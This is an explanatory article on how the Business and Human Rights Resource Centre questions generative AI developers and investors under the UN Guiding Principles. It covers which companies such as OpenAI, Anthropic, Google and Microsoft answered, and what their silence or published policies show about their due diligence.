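# The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's questions to generative AI companies about human rights

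## The Centre, the UN standard and how companies are questioned

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre is a non-profit organisation that invites companies to respond to allegations of human rights abuse and publishes their replies or the fact that they sent none. The charity directory Open Charities lists it at a London address, with a registration date of 24 March 2003. In December 2025 the Business and Human Rights Centre (2025) announced that it had dropped "Resource" from its name to make it simpler and closer to what the organisation does. It published its 2023 and 2024 work on generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or code) under the old name.

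The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre has more than 80 staff, who with their allies took up over 1,100 allegations in 2023, according to its *Annual impact report 2023/24*. Much of that work concerns mines, clothing factories and energy projects. The Centre publishes company profiles, a weekly bulletin, trackers that log allegations in a single industry, and benchmarks that score companies against one another. It states in its profile for the Grassroots Justice Network that it takes no donations from companies, company foundations or senior executives. It cannot force companies to answer its questions, and it judges the answers it gets by a United Nations standard.

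### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, have three parts. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by third parties, including businesses, and the UN text lists the means: policies, legislation, regulations and court rulings that "prevent, investigate, punish and redress such abuse". Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own duty. People harmed by a business must have access to a remedy, through the courts or through a complaints procedure outside them. BSR's *Human Rights Across the GenAI Value Chain* (2025), a presentation by a consultancy that advises companies on these matters, illustrates remedy with the case of an airline that paid damages after its chatbot gave a customer false information about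 discounts.

The Principles are not a treaty. The international lawyer Menno Kamminga writes in *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* (2015) that they are not legally binding by themselves but represent, at a minimum, widely backed ethical standards. Some governments have since written parts of them into legislation.

Nothing in the 2011 text is specific to AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applied the three parts to states and companies that buy AI systems, and noted in passing that the duty to protect and the responsibility to respect cover every stage of a system's life, including development. The UN human rights office has since gone further on the duties of states. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office holds that they must regulate private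 firms throughout the AI supply chain, from developers to data brokers and infrastructure providers.

### Due diligence in four steps

Under the Principles, a company carries out this responsibility through human rights due diligence, which means finding the harm it may do to people's rights, acting on it, tracking the results and reporting them. Under Principle 17, as reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 17*, a company must look at harm that it may cause or contribute to itself, and harm "directly linked to its operations, products or services by its business relationships". The work grows more complex with the size of the company and the severity of the risk, and it has to continue because the risks change.

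Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot in a country with an election in two months, and the chatbot sometimes gets facts about the voting wrong.

**Assess.** The developer first works out whose rights the chatbot could harm, and how badly. A wrong polling date can keep a person from voting, so the chatbot could harm the right to take part in politics as well as access to information. Testers ask the chatbot the questions voters are likely to ask, in the languages voters speak. The developer also talks to people outside the company, such as election officials and voters' groups, since Principle 18 calls for "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". BSR points out that children, older people and communities with poor access to technology are less able to spot a false answer, and that false answers may do more damage in countries without a free press. A written study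 of this kind is called a human rights impact assessment. In this example, it finds that the chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline one time in twenty.

The assessment also has to determine who is at fault. BSR traces the error in a similar case, a chatbot that gives taxpayers the wrong filing dates, through four companies. The data supplier's dataset lacked the dates. The company that trained the underlying model made choices that lowered its accuracy. Another company built the tax app on that model and, under commercial pressure to release it, skipped the extra training that would have improved the answers. The company that offered the app to the public never told users to check its answers. Each of the four could blame another, which is one reason why the Principles extend due diligence to business relationships.

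**Act.** The findings must reach the people who can change the product. Those people might have the chatbot send every question about voting to the electoral commission's website, or delay the release in that country until after the vote. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* cites a UN guide that defines mitigation as reducing the extent of a harm or the likelihood of a risk; any remaining harm calls for remedy. If a voter still misses the deadline, the developer must provide that remedy.

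How much a company must do about a harm depends on how closely it is involved. According to *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, by the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, a technology company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop or prevent it, while a company whose product is only linked to the harm through a business relationship should try to influence whoever is causing it. B-Tech adds that contributing can include cases in which a third party uses a company's product to do harm. Our developer is responsible for its own chatbot. If it sells the model to a news site that builds a separate service and removes the warnings, the sale does not automatically mean that the developer is only linked to any resulting harm.

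**Track.** After release, the developer checks whether the fix worked. It repeats the same test questions every week, compares the answers across languages, and reads complaints from users and election officials. If the chatbot still gives the wrong deadline one time in twenty in a minority language, the fix has failed for that language and the developer has to try something else.

**Communicate.** Finally, the developer tells the public what it found, what it changed and what risk remains, in enough detail for an outsider to judge its response. It then repeats the cycle for the next version of the model or the next election.

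The Centre's questions to companies are mostly about this last step. If a developer has done the first three carefully but told nobody, outsiders cannot tell it apart from a developer that did nothing.

### Investors, and the UN's advice on generative AI

The argument for holding investors to the same standard as companies that train chatbots has two parts. The Principles set out expected conduct for all business enterprises, and an investment firm is a business enterprise. Principle 17 also covers harm that a company is linked to through its business relationships, and a stake in an AI start-up is such a relationship. BSR accordingly places investors next to the chain of firms that make and use generative AI, with effects all along it. Amnesty International (2023), in research carried out with the Centre, also held that responsibility for the risks lies with states, developers and the investors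 who fund them, including venture capital firms.

In the election example, a fund with a stake in the developer would rarely have caused the wrong answers. But before investing, when a start-up is most likely to listen, the fund could have asked to see the impact assessment or made its money conditional on a fix. It is harder to say what the Principles expect of a fund that holds one per cent and has no seat on the board, though presumably it should use what influence it has.

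B-Tech exists to work out how the Principles apply to digital technology. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023) reprints B-Tech's first advice on generative AI, from September of that year. Because people use generative AI in so many ways, B-Tech wanted regulation under which companies would consider the full range of human rights. Under the same regulation, companies would deal consistently with the most severe risks. The work should cover both suppliers and end uses. As evidence that technology companies can do this, B-Tech cited an assessment of Google's celebrity recognition tool and another that Microsoft had commissioned on its business cloud and AI products. These are precedents, but the celebrity recognition tool is much narrower in scope than a chatbot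 that will answer nearly any question.

Two months later, the UN B-Tech Project published three longer documents based on six months of research and consultation: a main paper, a taxonomy of the human rights harms connected to generative AI, and an overview of what companies were doing. According to its *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023), states and companies should focus on effects on internationally agreed human rights, which give everyone the same norms and a common vocabulary, and states should combine regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency rules. B-Tech particularly emphasised the companies that develop the most advanced underlying models, whose due diligence would give everyone further along the chain a basis for managing risk. This may be because, as in the tax example, a firm that builds an app inherits the faults of the underlying model and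 may be unable to see them.

B-Tech has since moved towards advice for individual products. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports on a panel in Geneva in July 2026 about B-Tech's toolkit for AI developers. At the time, B-Tech was also working on a guide to due diligence for individual products. Panellists complained that most AI products sold in Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere, so due diligence becomes a compliance exercise that ends before the product arrives. Pria Chetty, who directs Research ICT Africa, argued that a product can comply fully where it was designed and still fail the community that receives it. A chatbot that passed its tests on American elections, for example, could easily fail Kenyan voters.

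### How the Centre questions companies

The Centre has three ways of finding out what a company does about human rights: response requests, questionnaires and reviews of published policies. Each produces a different kind of evidence, and the differences matter a good deal for generative AI.

A **response request** starts from an allegation, such as a campaign group's report accusing a company of abuse. If the Centre finds no sign that the company has already answered, it sends the company the allegation and invites a reply. It has done this since 2005. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Company Response Mechanism*, its public description of the procedure, gives no fixed deadline. Kamminga, a former trustee of the Centre, reports that its staff chase replies with further messages and phone calls to officials at different levels of the company. The Centre then publishes the allegation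 and reply together. If no reply comes, it says so in a line or two, as in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harita Group did not respond*, which records that the Centre invited the company to respond and that "The company did not." Not replying also lowers the company's response rate, which the Centre displays on its website.

At best, a reply reveals something new. In 2012 the Centre wrote to 11 electronics and car companies about a report by the campaign group Global Witness. The report concerned lobbying by the US Chamber of Commerce against a rule on minerals from Congolese conflict zones. Kamminga recounts that seven companies replied, and that Microsoft, General Electric and Motorola Solutions distanced themselves from the Chamber's position. The public thus learned that the Chamber did not speak for all its members.

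But the Centre publishes every reply, even one with little substance. HuffPost's *The Alchemy of Business and Human Rights (Part IV)*, a 2016 post on the site's contributor platform, gives an example of what counted as a response: an Indian hydropower company answered a long list of community demands with "Everything is resolved. Work resumed." The post also describes a land dispute in Colombia in which English-speaking readers of the Centre's site could find the oil company's version but almost nothing from the families on the other side. A response rate therefore measures willingness to reply. The Centre itself warns that the rate does not reflect a company's actual conduct, and calls it an indicator of openness to criticism.

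The reported response rate has also fallen. Kamminga counted 1,317 replies to 1,877 requests between 2005 and January 2014, or 70 per cent. The Centre now gives an average of 43 per cent. Companies may have become less willing to answer, or the Centre may be writing to more companies of the kind that never did. The two averages are not enough to tell which.

The Centre can send a **questionnaire** without an allegation against any company. It asks several companies the same questions about their policies and practice, which suits a new field where a risky process may exist long before anyone can document a victim. The main example for generative AI is the set of questions it sent in March 2024 to three large technology companies and a venture capital firm about their investments. The Centre gave them three weeks to reply, and more time if they needed it, according to the Business and Human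 Rights Resource Centre's *Big Tech remains silent about applying a human rights approach*. If a company does not reply, the Centre publishes a page that reports this in the headline and gives the date and subject of the request, such as its *Amazon did not reply to questions regarding human rights due diligence procedures*.

A good answer to a questionnaire can describe internal procedures that no public document mentions, and readers can compare the answers because every company gets the same questions. The answers are still the companies' own accounts of themselves. A company's failure to reply is harder to interpret here than when the Centre has asked it to respond to an allegation. Kamminga infers from the repeated phone calls that a company that never replies to an allegation has decided not to, but the Centre describes no such follow-up in its account of the 2024 questions. A company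 also has less to lose by ignoring a general inquiry than by leaving a specific accusation unanswered.

In a **review of published policies**, the Centre's researchers read what companies have already published, without sending them anything to answer. They look for documents such as a human rights policy (a public statement that the company will respect human rights, and how) or a responsible AI policy (the company's own rules for building and using AI). The Centre then publishes a record of which commitments exist. Its *Human rights defenders policy tracker*, for example, lists companies that have promised to support people who defend human rights or to forbid retaliation against critics. In another review, the Centre found that fewer than half of the companies facing allegations in 2022 over minerals for clean energy had a human rights policy.

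Anyone can check a finding of this kind against the documents, and it does not depend on whether the company answers questions. Reading the documents also reveals omissions. When the Centre read the responsible AI policies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2024, it found that none clearly explained how human rights due diligence applied to investment decisions. The companies might have had such a procedure and never published it. Companies also sometimes publish procedures they don't follow, which a reader can't tell from the policy alone.

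## Which generative AI companies were asked, and which answered

The Centre does not appear to have sent the main developers of generative AI a common questionnaire about their human rights policies. The closest it came was an April 2026 survey of 54 large US companies in five industries, which was not specific to AI. Otherwise the Centre has approached developers and their investors separately, on one subject at a time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, received four of the requests in the table, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received one.

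| Date | Who was asked | Subject | Reply or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2023 | OpenAI | Possible use of ChatGPT to manipulate democratic processes | No reply |
| December 2023 (published) | Ten venture capital funds and two start-up accelerators | Human rights due diligence by investors in generative AI | One of the 12 mentioned human rights due diligence |
| 21 March 2024 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Thrive Capital | Due diligence on investments in generative AI | No reply from any of the four |
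| July 2024 (published) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral, Perplexity, Inflection, You.com | Russian disinformation in chatbot answers | No reply from any of the ten |
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI | Alleged complicity in war crimes in Gaza | No reply |
| 4 December 2025 | OpenAI | Fake videos of immigration raids, allegedly made with its Sora video generator | Reply published 12 December |
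| April 2026 | 54 large US companies in five industries | Staff, budget and scope of human rights work | 13 replies, published without names |

The Centre has also sent other requests. In July 2026 its *OpenAI* page showed a response rate of 15 per cent. If that is the share of requests answered, OpenAI has probably received at least 13 requests and answered at least two, because no smaller numbers give 15 per cent.

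### ChatGPT and democracy, March 2023

The Centre's first request in the table came a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It invited the company to respond to Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. They argued that people could use generative AI, particularly ChatGPT, to manipulate democratic processes. They were warning about possible misuse, so OpenAI had no specific incident to confirm or deny.

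OpenAI did not reply, and it is unclear how long it had to do so. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI did not respond to concerns about ChatGPT's potential impact* (2023) is dated Sunday 12 March, one day after the invitation. That may only be the day the Centre opened the entry, but if it was also the deadline, OpenAI had one weekend to reply.

### The investors, 2023 and 2024

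Later in 2023 the Centre and Amnesty International USA studied investors in generative AI. They picked the ten venture capital funds with the largest investments in generative AI and the two accelerators with the most active investments in the field. An accelerator gives very young companies training and a little money, usually in return for shares. According to Amnesty International USA's *Silicon Shadows*, the researchers read what each firm had published about its human rights policies and then surveyed the firms.

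The two organisations chose investors because early-stage funding strongly influences which technologies reach the market. In *Silicon Shadows* (2023), the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's briefing page for the study, they argued that funds pursuing profit often overlook human rights risks, and that the extraordinary sums going into generative AI made this more serious.

Among the 12 biggest backers of generative AI, three firms mentioned a commitment to responsible technology. One mentioned a commitment to human rights, one mentioned human rights due diligence, and one mentioned support for the companies in its portfolio. These counts may overlap, so between six and nine firms mentioned none of these things.

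Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence* (2023) said that hardly any of the firms were taking steps to safeguard human rights, which fits the counts. Amnesty International USA's press release of the same title went further, accusing leading firms of having "refused to implement basic human rights due diligence processes" that the UN Guiding Principles mandate. The counts record what firms mentioned. They don't show that anyone asked a fund to adopt such a process and was refused, and the Principles are not legally binding.

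The study also left out some of the largest investors. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were outspending venture capital firms on generative AI start-ups. By April 2024, Microsoft had committed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $4 billion and Google $2 billion into Anthropic. Microsoft had also announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and promised that the deal would bring world-leading standards of responsible AI. Britain's competition authority had said it would examine the role of large technology companies in AI start-ups.

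On 21 March 2024, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre sent questions to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that the Financial Times had described as still investing steadily in generative AI. The Centre's *Google did not reply to questions regarding human rights due diligence procedures* describes their subject as Google's due diligence when it invests in generative AI start-ups and companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build generative AI, but the questions were about their investments. The Centre did not send the questions to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were receiving much of the money.

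The three-week deadline ended on 11 April. On 16 April the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reported that none of the four companies had replied. It called this contrary to commitments of transparency and stakeholder engagement, but did not name the commitments. Its account described the questions in general terms without reproducing them, so an outsider cannot tell how much time or legal work the answers would have required.

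The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre could establish some facts from the companies' published policies without their help. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each had a human rights policy and a responsible AI policy. All three, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed up in 2023 to the Biden administration's voluntary commitments on safe, secure and transparent AI. But the Centre found that none of the three responsible AI policies clearly explained due diligence on investments.

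This finding covers only the responsible AI policies, and a company could just as easily have described its checks on investments in its human rights policy or in a document for shareholders. The word "clearly" also means that a policy may have mentioned the matter vaguely. Still, no company pointed the Centre to a good procedure, which would have taken only a two-line email.

### Ten chatbot makers and Russian disinformation, July 2024

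In its widest request to developers, the Centre wrote to ten chatbot makers about the same allegation. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had tested whether their chatbots would repeat false stories from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive living in Moscow. The stories ran on websites that posed as local newspapers, and NewsGuard found that some chatbots cited these fake newspapers as authoritative sources.

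NewsGuard put 57 prompts to each chatbot, 570 in all. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the results:

- 152 answers contained the false story.
- 29 repeated it with a disclaimer.
- 245 debunked it.
- 144 were refusals to respond.

NewsGuard's headline figure, that chatbots spread the disinformation 32 per cent of the time, counts answers with a disclaimer as failures. Without those answers, the figure is 27 per cent. That is still bad for products that people use to look things up, though the test measured how chatbots handle prompts about known falsehoods, not how often an ordinary user would run into one.

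None of the ten companies replied to the Centre, including the best-known developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and smaller firms such as Mistral and You.com. The Centre's summary gives only combined totals for the ten chatbots, so a company whose chatbot had done badly had no individual score to explain. A company whose chatbot had debunked every story could still have replied to say so.

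In January 2025, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Anthropic* page listed this as the Centre's only request for a response from the company. One unanswered message about one audit is weak evidence for any general claim about how Anthropic deals with human rights groups.

### OpenAI in 2025: Gaza and Sora

On 29 April 2025 the Centre invited OpenAI to respond to the most serious allegation in the table. Recent reports had raised concerns about the company's potential complicity in war crimes in the context of Israel's war in Gaza. OpenAI did not respond. The Centre's entry, *OpenAI did not respond to the allegations over its complicity*, records this in two sentences and does not describe what OpenAI allegedly supplied, or to whom. The entry is evidence that the Centre put an allegation to OpenAI, but not of whether the allegation is true.

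A year later OpenAI did answer another organisation's questions about military use. Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 about the human rights risks of the military use of generative AI, asking for information and a response to those risks. It had not written to either company on the subject before. According to Amnesty International's *Global*, a page that publishes the correspondence, OpenAI replied within a week, and Anthropic had not replied by the time of publication.

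The Centre had received its own reply a few months earlier, about Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *AI-generated videos of ICE raids are wildly viral on Facebook*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, had described an account full of fake footage of American immigration officers seizing people at work. In one video, a woman screams for her baby while an officer restrains her. Text in the videos covered exactly the three areas where Sora puts its watermark, and 404 Media was able to make very similar videos with Sora. From this and the style of the footage, it concluded that Sora was the source. It called hiding the watermark "incredibly easy".

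The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre put these allegations to OpenAI on 4 December 2025 and published the answer eight days later. Its *OpenAI responds to concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that people create and share AI videos with many different tools, so dealing with deception takes an effort by the whole industry. OpenAI said that Sora puts a visible, moving watermark on downloaded videos and attaches data about their origin in a format called C2PA. It also said that it has internal systems for working out whether a video came from its tools, that its rules forbid deceptive use, and that it acts when it detects a violation.

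OpenAI gave the Centre a more substantive answer about disinformation than nine other chatbot makers did. But the complaint was that people were covering up the watermark, and in the passage the Centre quotes, OpenAI offers the watermark as a safeguard without addressing that problem. Its internal systems might identify a video whose watermark somebody has hidden, but they don't help a Facebook user or a reporter who wants to check a clip. OpenAI also doesn't mention in the passage any assessment of the harm to immigrants, whom the videos were said to dehumanise.

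Sam Gregory, director of the video and human rights non-profit WITNESS, had made much the same criticisms of Sora. In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails*, Gregory argues that safeguards built for OpenAI's own app fail once a video moves to other platforms, where origin data is lost and people remove the watermark. He adds that OpenAI had not supported journalists and campaigners who needed practical tools to detect fakes.

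OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), in The Verge, reports that the tool seemed to have used a huge amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources thought it was behind its competitors. The decision should not be credited to the Centre's request. The day before the news came out, OpenAI was still publishing advice on using Sora safely and promising stricter protections for videos of children and teenagers. Gregory was angry that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of the harm.

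### Policies and staffing at large US companies, 2025 and 2026

The Centre's broader work on American companies covers some of the firms that ignored the 2024 questionnaire. In November 2025 it published a review of 54 companies in technology, clothing, mining and energy, cars, and food, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It chose them by their Fortune 500 rank and their presence in existing human rights benchmarks, according to its *US corporate human rights index methodology*. Researchers then looked for public statements on matters such as the Guiding Principles, due diligence and senior oversight of human rights. Before publishing, the Centre invited the companies to point out any public information it had missed.

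It found that the core human rights policies had barely changed during 2025, but some AI policies had. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Business and human rights in the United States* notes that Google dropped its promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons in 2025. OpenAI had reportedly removed its ban on military uses in 2024, and Meta had reportedly taken a similar step. A company can therefore keep its general promise to respect human rights while removing a specific rule that would have limited its military sales.

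In April 2026 the Centre contacted the 54 companies again to ask how the size of their human rights teams, their budgets and the scope of their work had changed. Thirteen answered, just under a quarter. The Centre's *Retreat or respect* reports that five had cut human rights staff since November 2024, one by close to 30 per cent, while four had kept their numbers level and four had added people. Three had cut their budgets, one by 40 per cent. Seven said the focus or scope of the work had changed.

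The Centre withheld the companies' names to encourage them to reply. This may well have produced more answers, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft was among the 13, or whether any of the figures comes from a company that builds generative AI.

A parallel survey of people who had left or lost human rights jobs since November 2024 drew 85 responses from around the world. Ethical concerns had recently led one respondent to leave a major US technology company, which the Centre also does not name. The respondent said the company had moved its policy work away from human rights and towards the priorities of the current administration.

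## What silence and written policies show about a company's conduct

Principle 21 of the UN Guiding Principles covers communication, the last step of due diligence. A company should be ready to explain publicly how it addresses its effects on people's rights, particularly when affected people or their representatives raise concerns. If its work carries severe risks, it should report formally.

*Accusations and actions*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's review of ten years of requests to technology companies, argues that due diligence includes listening to affected people, which requires a company to respond to allegations. The Centre says companies that don't respond are "falling at the first fence of corporate accountability".

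The strongest form of the argument doesn't depend on guessing what happens inside a company. If a developer doesn't share its study of a chatbot's errors, voters misled by the chatbot can't correct the study's mistakes or use it to seek a remedy. A company that neither publishes its work nor answers questions about it has failed this step, no matter how good that work is.

But Principle 21 does not require a company to answer the Centre's letters. A company can meet it by publishing a report, and may withhold legitimate commercial secrets. A developer that ignores the Centre but publishes a good account of its risks has therefore done most of what the principle requires. The companies have published a fair amount of material.

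### What the companies publish and whom they answer

In a letter to Amnesty International of 12 May 2026 on its position on military use, OpenAI (2026) says its usage policies forbid customers to use its services for war crimes, genocide, torture or mass domestic surveillance. The policies also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in fields such as national security without human review. OpenAI says it builds human safety, human rights and human control into how its models behave. Its agreement with the US Department of War rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI promises to back up the contract with technical blocks and embedded staff who watch for problems.

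Some of the commitments in OpenAI's answer are specific enough for outsiders to hold the company to them, but nearly all of the answer concerns just one of the four steps, acting on risks. OpenAI does not say whose rights its military work might harm, whom it consulted, or whether it carried out a human rights impact assessment before signing. It does not mention the Guiding Principles. Its surveillance limit covers only domestic surveillance, although the Principles protect people in every country. If OpenAI finds a breach, it will "work with the Department to remediate", which may not help the person harmed.

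OpenAI has since published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which calls for AI that reinforces democratic accountability and human judgement. In its principles for such partnerships, OpenAI concedes that AI can "amplify state power" and create risks that existing laws and oversight may not anticipate. An impact assessment could start from these risks, but it would also have to identify who faces them and how severely.

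Google links its AI work more directly to the UN standard. Alexandria Walden of Google described its approach at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 (transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*, 2025). A corporate policy commits Google to the Guiding Principles. Its board reviews human rights risks, and a human rights programme applies the policy across its products. Google's AI principles build on these commitments, and its technical teams look for risks by red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Walden added, "Obviously, it doesn't mean that we're doing it perfectly".

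Google and Microsoft gave more detail at a later panel, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*. Google described requirements for each model, guardrails for each application, executive review and monitoring after launch. Microsoft described its Office of Responsible AI and a programme for sensitive uses. If these procedures work as described, they cover much of the first three steps of due diligence.

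Developers also report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, through a voluntary framework that grew out of a G7 initiative, the Hiroshima AI Process. Every company that takes part answers the same questions. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, probed GPT-4o before its launch. It also lists election safeguards: OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for targeted political persuasion and bars customers from building tools that impersonate candidates.

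A human rights specialist would recognise much of this as due diligence under another name. OpenAI sorts risks into types such as compliance, security, reputational and operational, and weighs the possible impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself. Human rights due diligence differs partly because it is about the risk to people, and a harm can be severe for a small group without doing much damage to a company's reputation.

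Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains much less. Most of the answers refer to the company's Transparency Hub, a website with its commitments and model reports. One question lists several kinds of information, including results of evaluations for human rights risks, and asks which the company publishes. Anthropic replies that it publishes all of them, but doesn't name a document specifically about human rights.

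Some companies come closer to the formal reporting that Principle 21 describes. Meta (2026) published its human rights report for 2025 in August, covering its progress on its commitments to the Guiding Principles. Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report* describes the responsibility to respect human rights as more important than ever as AI changes rapidly. When the digital rights group Access Now wrote to large technology companies about their records, only Meta and Microsoft had replied by 20 October, according to the group's *Big Tech 2025 RDR Index*.

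### Does silence mean that a company does no due diligence?

Between January 2013 and December 2023, the Centre sent over 700 requests to over 300 technology companies, which answered 48 per cent of them. The response rate fell from 57 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2023. The Centre calls the fall a concern "even accounting for our expanded outreach", but it does not give a rate for a fixed group of companies, so part of the fall may come from a change in which companies it wrote to. The same is true of its response rate across all industries. Only about the last year of this period came after ChatGPT's release, so the figures mostly describe older parts of the industry, such as social media and telecommunications.

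The Centre also compared companies by the policies they had published and the schemes they had joined. Members of the UN Global Compact pledge to follow principles on matters such as human rights and labour. The Global Network Initiative brings companies together with campaigners, academics and investors to work on free expression and privacy.

| Technology companies | Requests answered, 2013–2023 |
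|---|---|
| With a human rights policy | 62% |
| With transparency reports | 54% |
| With a business code of conduct | 44% |
| With none of these three | 36% |
| In the UN Global Compact | 65% |
| In the Global Network Initiative | 60% |
| In neither scheme | 37% |

The Centre takes the pattern as support for public commitments, which it says demonstrate "a genuine willingness to address human rights concerns". It may be right, but company size could also explain these correlations. A large company is more likely to have staff who write human rights policies, and the same staff can answer letters.

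Suppose, for illustration, that large companies answer 70 per cent of requests and small ones 30 per cent, whether or not they have a policy. Suppose also that large companies receive 80 per cent of the requests sent to companies with a policy, but only 15 per cent of those sent to companies without one. The response rates would then be 62 per cent for companies with a policy and 36 per cent for those without, the same as the Centre's figures, even though having a policy made no difference. To rule out company size as the explanation, the Centre would have to compare companies of similar size.

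Even at face value, the figures suggest that one unanswered request is weak evidence about a company's conduct. Companies with a human rights policy left 38 per cent of requests unanswered, and companies with no policy, code or report left 64 per cent. If a reader first thinks a company is equally likely to be in either group, one unanswered request raises the probability that it has no policy, code or report from 50 to about 63 per cent. Having a policy is also only a rough sign of due diligence.

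Each further silence from a company adds less evidence than the first, because the same habit of not replying can explain them all. Apple answered none of the 13 requests it received over the decade. If each silence counted as independent evidence, the odds would be nearly 900 to one that Apple had no human rights policy. Apple does have one, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre noted in June 2026 that the company was still publishing detailed human rights reports. Response rates alone would not distinguish Apple from the messaging service Telegram, which answered none of its 11 requests and for which the Centre could find no public policies.

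Companies also choose whom they answer. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals, convenes a coalition of 64 investors who question technology companies about ethical AI. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that 52 of 76 companies responded to the investors, including those that only acknowledged the message, and that 31 agreed to meet them.

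Of the 76 companies, 19 dealt only with the Alliance's researchers and 17 only with the investors, though the totals in the report's company-by-company table differ slightly. So nearly half the companies would have looked silent to someone who tried only the other route. Larger companies aren't always more responsive, either. Those that dealt only with the researchers had, on average, twice the revenue of those that dealt only with the investors.

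Microsoft did not answer the Centre's March 2024 questions about investments or its July 2024 request about Russian disinformation. Yet it was the only one of the world's five largest technology companies to engage actively with the investors, and it gave them access to its chief responsible AI officer. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta gave the investors a cursory acknowledgement at most. The Centre could fairly reply that the public learns nothing from a private meeting with shareholders, and that the people a product harms rarely own shares in the company.

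Anthropic's failure to answer Amnesty about military use also probably doesn't reflect indifference. Three months before Amnesty wrote, Anthropic had refused to give the US government unrestricted access to its systems and had asked for guardrails on autonomous weapons targeting and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the government deemed the company a national security risk, and Anthropic sued. The Centre lists the refusal among the "limited steps" that technology companies have taken towards respecting human rights. A company in court over military use may have legal reasons to say little about it. But the refusal is not an impact assessment, and Anthropic could have sent Amnesty a short account of its position.

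The subject of a request also affects whether a company answers. The 48 per cent figure comes from requests about allegations, so it can't be used to predict how many companies will answer a questionnaire. A company accused of complicity in war crimes has to consider that a plaintiff might quote its reply in court. A former human rights employee of a large US oil and gas company told the Centre that lawyers there were "limiting disclosure" to reduce risk, and lawyers at technology companies presumably do the same. Legal risk may be why OpenAI answered Amnesty's broader questions about military use but not the Centre's request about Gaza.

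Describing a procedure carries less legal risk than answering an allegation, and a company with a good procedure has something to gain by describing it. Silence in reply to a questionnaire is therefore somewhat better evidence that a procedure is missing than silence about an allegation is evidence that the allegation is true, provided that the questions reached someone who could answer them. The company may still have had other priorities. The Centre can justifiably say that silent companies have not shown it their due diligence, but silence alone cannot establish that they do none.

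### Does a written policy mean that a company follows it?

The Centre's index of 54 large US companies records their policies and commitments as of 31 August 2025. Among companies that build generative AI, it covers Alphabet, Amazon, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots have drawn much of the attention, do not appear to be in it, probably because the Centre chose companies partly by their Fortune 500 rank.

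The finding that core commitments stayed largely unchanged in 2025 is about the wording of companies' policies. On its *US corporate human rights* page, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre says that it does not evaluate the quality of the policies or decide whether a statement is good enough to "count". Each company's entry is a table of topics, filled with quotations from the company's documents or with the words "No evidence".

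The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Alphabet July 2025* (2025) quotes Google's statement that its human rights programme manages due diligence, including impact assessments. The quotation omits which AI products Google has assessed and what it found. Under human rights reporting, the entry lists only a report on Google's suppliers. The entry is more specific about oversight, recording that in 2020 the board gave its audit committee explicit responsibility for civil and human rights.

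A company's AI policy can also have little connection to its human rights policy. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Meta July 2025* (2025), Meta's general policy commits it to the Guiding Principles. But the statements the index quotes under "Responsible AI" cover safeguards for image and voice features and the risks of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They do not refer to human rights as such, although some of the safeguards protect privacy.

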